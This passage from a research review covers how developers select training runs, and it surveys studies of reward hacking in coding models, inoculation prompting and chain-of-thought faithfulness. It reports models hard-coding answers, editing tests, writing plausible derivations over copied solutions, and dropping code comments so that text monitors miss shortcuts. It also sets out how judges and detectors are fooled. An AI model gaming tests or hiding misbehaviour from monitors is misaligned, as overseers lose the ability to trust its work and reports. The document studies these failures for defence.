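Detection is imperfect in practice. When the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and discarded the runs it flagged, two of the three training runs still ended in gaming. A judge that flags too many honest runs also leaves little to train on, so the few gamed runs it misses have a large influence.

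Wong and colleagues followed this up with ten training runs per method and found that simple penalties mostly failed. Models learned to write gamed code that the judge accepted, for example by adding innocent-looking explanations. Judges that were not used in training also lost accuracy on the same runs, so checking a trained model with a different judge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Stronger judges were more robust. When the detector read the model's internal activations, penalties also taught the model to change those activations. Discarding flagged runs did not, but it left the gaming that the detector had missed from the start. No method fully removed gaming without some loss of performance.

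### Changing the training prompt

When Azarbal and colleagues trained a model with a prompt that encouraged gaming less than the one that had produced the runs, gaming rose. *Inoculation prompting* does the reverse by adding a request for gaming to the training prompt and leaving it out after training. Because the prompt asked for the gamed code, training on it does less to teach the model to game when nobody asks.

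In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2-7B on solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With an ordinary training prompt, the model learned to hard-code answers too. When the prompt included an instruction that the code should work only on the given test, the model later gamed tests less and solved more problems. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training, although the fine-tuning data contained no honest solutions.

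Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from naming the behaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), though, later work by Riché and Warncke attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. In a separate experiment on flattery, just changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

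Results in reinforcement learning are weaker. *Steering RL Training* found that some models hardly gamed after inoculation, while others did so almost all the time. The wording that reduced gaming the most also reduced performance the most. It also notes that Anthropic's study successfully used inoculation for a different purpose, to stop gaming from spreading into wider misbehaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

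Forbidding gaming in the prompt is risky. Khalifa and colleagues tried two such warnings during reinforcement learning. Both quickly reduced gaming, but the share of puzzles solved honestly settled near 40% with the milder warning and fell to zero with the stricter one.

| Remedy | Experiment | Test-gaming | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gamed runs before fine-tuning | Khalifa and colleagues | Near 0% | About 78%, the best result |
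| Penalise gamed runs | Khalifa and colleagues | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Penalise gamed runs, perfect detection | *Steering RL Training* | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Discard gamed runs, perfect detection | *Steering RL Training* | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Forbid gaming in the prompt | Khalifa and colleagues | Below 20% | 0% or about 40% |
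| Request gaming in the training prompt | Khalifa and colleagues | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Request gaming in the training prompt | *Steering RL Training* | Varied widely between runs | Lower with the most protective wording |
| Request gaming in the training prompt | Wichers and colleagues | Lower than with an ordinary prompt | Higher than with an ordinary prompt |

The last row is the closest to training on selected runs because it is the only one for fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. But all of its runs were gamed, and the method might have less effect on a set with a few gamed runs among thousands of honest ones. Wichers and colleagues did find that adding the request to entirely honest data caused no significant loss of performance.

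Telling the model in advance that gaming is acceptable doesn't seem to offer the same protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that follows from learning to game tests.

### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks also affects how soon gaming takes over. When Wong and colleagues replaced some hard problems with easier ones, 60% of unmonitored training runs ended in gaming, compared with all runs on the hard set. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from gaming it. The hard problems that both Ahmad and colleagues and Gureja and colleagues found so useful for training may therefore also encourage gaming the most.

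Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and found that moving from easy problems to hard ones made gaming worse. They also found that a model's rate of gaming before training doesn't determine how soon gaming becomes dominant, since some models that rarely gamed at first took it up quickly. A developer who finds almost no gaming in a few hundred runs sampled before training therefore knows little about how the model will behave later.

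## Whether reasoning quality can be measured

Most of the process scores in the training experiments measure how orderly a run was or how convincing it looked to a judge. The scores helped choose useful runs, but that doesn't show that they measure sound reasoning.

### What structural scores and judges detect

AgentLens and TQS measure features such as order, repetition and focus, not whether what the model wrote is true. A model that misdiagnoses a bug can still search, edit and test in a sensible order, and its run will score well. Neither method would lower the score of the leap-year run, where correct code follows a false claim that century years are never leap years.

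A language model that reads the trace could reject this run, because its training data probably included the fact that 2000 was a leap year. It could also detect that the code contradicts the claim. Detecting a false claim is harder in an unfamiliar codebase, where the claim might be about what an internal function returns. A judge that reads only the trace then has nothing to compare the claim with.

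Judges can also accept a false account because it reads well. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small Qwen models on programming problems whose prompts contained the solution and an instruction not to cheat. The models learned to copy the solution and write a plausible derivation above it. Qwen2.5-32B, as the judge, had an F1 score below 0.1 at detecting the copied solutions. (F1 combines the share of cheating runs that a detector flags with the share of the runs it flags that are cheating, and 1 is perfect.) In a similar experiment on mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter judge reached about 0.7, mostly by finding logical errors.

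Today's judges are much stronger than these, and larger judges generally did better in the paper. But cheating was harder to detect in stronger models, whose traces were better written. In self-training, the model improves each round, so a judge that works in the first round may fail later.

### Whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from correctness, as four possible leap-year runs show.

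| Reasoning in the trace | Code | Is the reasoning true? | Does the code depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the full rule | Full rule | Yes | Yes |
| States the full rule, but the model would have written the same code anyway | Full rule | Yes | No |
| "Every four years" | Divisible by 4 | No | Yes |
| "Centuries are never leap years" | Full rule, from memory | No | No |

A careful reader can fill in the third column, but the last column requires an experiment on the model because the first two runs may contain exactly the same text.

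Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately, much as Yu and colleagues later did to measure causal importance. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and checked whether its answer changed.

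In this study, the reasoning trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems. Larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks, possibly because they could answer more questions without them. The study is old, but it suggests that traces are least reliable on tasks that are easy for the model.

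*LIFT* (2025) expresses the cutting test as a formula. Let $P_k$ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer when it has only the question and the first $k$ of the trace's $n$ steps. The score for step $i$ is

$$s_i=\ln\frac{P_n}{P_{i-1}}.$$

The score measures how much less likely the answer becomes when step $i$ and everything after it are removed. With $i=1$, it compares the full trace with no trace. Suppose a model writes the full leap-year rule 90% of the time after working it out and 30% of the time with no trace. The score is $\ln(0.9/0.3)\approx1.1$. If a trace with the false claim about centuries lowers the chance of the correct code from 95% to 80%, the score is about −0.17, which correctly shows that the trace didn't help. But if a trace that says "every four years" raises the chance of the divisible-by-4 code from 5% to 95%, the score is about 2.9, the highest of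 the three. A developer who selected runs by this score alone would prefer the run with the wrong rule.

Tests that remove a step from the reasoning also take a lot of compute on software tasks. Removing a step changes which commands the model runs next, so the developer may have to repeat the rest of the run.

### Whether models admit to using hints

Another test puts a hint about the answer into the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, using both correct and deliberately wrong hints. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude's traces mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

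Later tests found higher rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test, so the higher rates don't prove that newer models are more likely to disclose hints. Differences in the questions, the hints and how disclosures were counted must explain much of the difference in rates. Even within the paper, a second scoring method raised one model's rate from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered another's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

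Measurements also depend on which text researchers examine. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), another test of 12 models, the models mentioned a hint only in their thinking text in 55.4% of the cases where it influenced them, and in neither the thinking text nor the visible answer in a further 11.8%. A developer who trains on a teacher's runs but can see only its visible answers would therefore miss most of these mentions.

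Asking the model to explain itself is not a good substitute. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a thought into a model's trace, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and then checking whether the model admitted the thought's influence. The inserted thoughts affected the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge this.

Hint tests measure how open a model is in general. They can't identify which ordinary runs are faithful, because those runs contain no planted hint, and the tests measure nothing if the model ignores the hints. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends combining hint tests with tests that alter the trace and tests that reword it to check for information hidden in the phrasing. It found no leading developer that reports all three kinds of test.

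### Whether a trace must be correct to teach

Selecting runs with sound reasoning improves a student model's code only if unsound reasoning is worse training material. Two experiments suggest that student models can tolerate a surprising amount of unsound reasoning in their training data.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a step-by-step record of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step exactly. The researchers then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes. This turned every example into an extreme form of what this report calls a lucky run, with a correct path but reasoning about a different maze.

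| Training set | Correct paths on the same kind of maze | Correct paths on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Mazes that can have loops, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Mazes that can have loops, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Traces helped a lot on the mazes without loops, even when they were about the wrong maze. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they still did better than the others in all four comparisons in the table. Fine-tuning the pre-trained Qwen3-8B in the same ways gave largely consistent results.

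The experiment also shows that rewarding correct answers doesn't always improve reasoning. When the researchers continued training the models with reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces of mazes that can have loops rose in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on mazes without loops kept almost all its traces valid, so the decline isn't inevitable.

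One result favours selecting runs by their reasoning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first and recovered only when a large share were swapped. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. Runs that pass the tests are a mixture of sound and lucky ones, so they are closer to the partly swapped set than to the fully swapped one.

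Li, Cao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on mathematics with a much larger student model in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained it again on the damaged versions. The table shows the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

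| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unchanged | 66.3% |
| Same number with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

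Wrong answers and wrong numbers in the training data did little harm until every digit was random. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. The student model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was no earlier step to reconsider.

The small differences in the table are unreliable. Most of the 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong answers comes from three of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The solutions with wrong answers may also have come from harder problems, as the failed runs did in *OpenCodeReasoning*.

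Traces from another problem helped in the maze experiment but did great harm in the mathematics experiment. The difference is probably that a swapped maze trace is still one complete search in the right order. Li and colleagues assembled each mathematics trace from steps of many different solutions, so the steps no longer followed from one another.

### What this implies for selecting sound runs

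If a student learns mainly from the order and coherence of the steps, filtering runs by whether each claim is true may add little to the student's benchmark score. That would help explain why TQS, which never checks a claim, selected runs that trained a student almost as well as GPT-4o's selections did. It would also explain why failed runs by a strong teacher are so useful.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to code, the most important being that the researchers damaged the traces at random. A student can't learn a habit from random digits, but a model's own lucky runs repeat the same mistakes. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will do so in many runs, and self-training will reinforce the error.

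Software work also differs from mazes because a coding agent's reasoning determines which files it opens and which commands it runs, while a maze trace leads only to a path. A false belief can therefore waste the agent's next twenty steps. Li and colleagues included 5,000 coding problems in their main training set, but they damaged only mathematics solutions and tested the results only on mathematics.

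The code experiments by Slinko and colleagues and by Gureja and colleagues show that correct content helps, but only by two or three points.

None of these scores would reveal a change in the model's goals. GPT-4o-mini learned to game tests from training on runs with honest code but suspicious reasoning, so the content of a trace can matter even when its arithmetic errors don't. Developers therefore have more reason to filter out traces with reasoning about whether to cheat than traces with a wrong intermediate number.

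### How early the model could have passed

Some measures depend less on how a trace is worded. Wang and colleagues propose one called TRACE, which adapts a test by Lanham and colleagues that cuts a model's reasoning short. It is based on the idea that a model usually exploits a loophole because that is easier than solving the task, so it could pass even if its reasoning were cut off long before the end.

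The procedure cuts the trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve. In an invented example, a model is cut off after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace. If it solves the task honestly, its pass rates might be 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.25. If it copies a leaked answer, they might be 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.93. The procedure flags runs that score above the model's average before training.

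On the programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6, while the judge that read the traces stayed below 0.1. On mathematics, TRACE's F1 was close to 1. TRACE also worked when the loophole was in the grader. One mathematics grader accepted any negative number, and a model learned to reason normally and then add a minus sign at the end. The judge did not flag the trace, but the model already gave negative answers when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

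A model can also score high without cheating. If it knows the leap-year rule by heart, it can pass with no reasoning trace, so even its sound runs would score close to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks that need long reasoning, and that a model that keeps writing after finding the answer will score too high. For choosing training runs, TRACE is most useful on hard tasks, where an early pass is suspicious.

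Judges also did better when exploiting the loophole took work. If the prompt gave the answer as a calculation, the model had to write the calculation down, and a judge could see it. This gives some support to trusting reasoning traces on tasks that the model can't solve without them.

### What a detector learns from its labels

A developer could also train a detector on labelled runs, but the choice of labels matters. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 runs by Qwen3-8B on competition problems. In some runs, the model could edit the tests. GPT-5.4 examined the final code and tests and labelled a run as a shortcut if Qwen3-8B had, for example, changed a test or hard-coded an answer.

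The researchers then trained each detector twice, once to recognise any shortcut and once to recognise only successful shortcuts, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. They scored each version by how often it rated a run with a shortcut as more suspicious than a run without one on the same problem, so guessing would score 0.5.

Where the model could edit the tests, the main detectors trained on behaviour scored between 0.96 and 0.998. Those trained on success scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most of them rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest runs. This happened because only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in this part of the training data succeeded, so the success labels marked about 97% of them as clean. Where the tests were read-only, far more shortcuts succeeded, and the gap between the two kinds of detector was much smaller.

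The same problem could affect any process score tuned to predict test results, since the score may reward whatever passes instead of sound reasoning. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers seems to have avoided this, but only on school mathematics.

HackTrace's main novelty is reading the model's internal activations while the model writes the code, which adds only a few milliseconds. But a simple detector using 22 features of the finished code and tests scored 0.985 overall, compared with 0.987 for the best detector based on activations alone and 0.997 for a combination. So a developer choosing among finished runs may not need the activations.

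HackTrace also detects only shortcuts, and the labels never depended on the trace, so it would not be expected to flag the leap-year run, which had correct code and a false claim. The model was prompted to pass "by any means necessary", which made shortcuts far more common than they would be in ordinary runs.

### Judges that run checks

A judge can run programs to check some of a model's claims instead of trusting them. In *INTERLOCK*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much this improves training data. They had Qwen3.6-27B attempt office tasks, such as planning a schedule or recovering from a supply shortage, then trained it on its own accepted runs. One judge read a text description of the files before and after the run. The other could open the files and write scripts to check them. Both judges used the same underlying model and rubrics, and the researchers report equal training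 budgets.

| Selection | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| Judge that reads text | 13.2 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| Judge that runs checks | 18.3 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 77.9 |

The four benchmarks cover office software, professional documents and legal work. The judge that ran checks selected better training data on all of them and wrote only 11% more text per run. On AutomationBench, the two students differed by 31 tasks out of 600. Luck in the evaluation is unlikely to explain that gap, even if the students solved tasks independently. As in most of these experiments, the researchers trained only one student per judge.

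In one of their examples, a recovery plan allocated 970 units of a part when only 770 were available. A reader could miss the error, but a script that adds up the allocations catches it.

Both judges rated the finished files, so the experiment did not directly measure reasoning. A similar judge could check reasoning about code by turning claims in the trace into tests. For example, the claim "Century years are never leap years" implies that the function should return False for 2000. If the judge runs the code and gets True, the trace is inconsistent with the code. The earlier argument that no test suite can separate a sound run from a lucky run with identical code does not apply here, because these tests come from the trace and differ between the two runs. The method works only for claims that predict something a program can check, and nobody in these experiments has tried it as a training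 filter.

### Whether selection makes traces less informative

Some researchers object to using traces in training, because people also read them to check whether a model is misbehaving. When developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor, it can learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Wang and colleagues cite this finding and expect that a model penalised for passing early under their own measure would similarly learn to cheat only at the end of its trace.

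Jiang and colleagues used a detector based only on the words in the finished files as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Within 240 steps, its accuracy on the model's passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The model was still taking shortcuts but had mostly stopped writing comments in its code. A detector based on activations, which had not been used in the training, still flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

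Filtering a fixed set of runs once should carry less risk, because the model wrote them before the filter had any influence on it. There is also a limit to how much one filter can change the mix. Suppose a share $p$ of passing runs has some unwanted feature, such as a hidden shortcut, and the filter keeps a share $a$ of all passing runs. Even if it keeps every run with that feature, their new share is at most

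$$\frac{p}{a}.$$

If 1% of runs hide a shortcut ($p = 0.01$) and the filter keeps half of all runs ($a = 0.5$), the share can rise to 2% at most. If the model reproduces the selected mix exactly and the developer repeats this for $k$ rounds, the limit becomes $p/a^k$, or 32% after five rounds. Self-training over many rounds is therefore closer to repeated reward. The formula limits only the share of these runs in the training data, and a student may generalise from a few examples, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did when about 1% of their training runs were gamed.

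Even a single round can make traces less honest if the judge rejects runs in which the model admits to a shortcut. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passing runs contain a shortcut, and the model mentions it in ten of them. A judge that reads only the traces rejects those ten. This halves the number of shortcuts in the training set, but the model mentions none of those that remain. Rejecting runs for shortcuts found in the code avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the model mentioned them.

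Hint tests can help detect the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends comparing faithfulness scores before and after this stage of training. If a model uses hints as often as before but mentions them less, its traces have become less informative, even if the judge gives them high scores.
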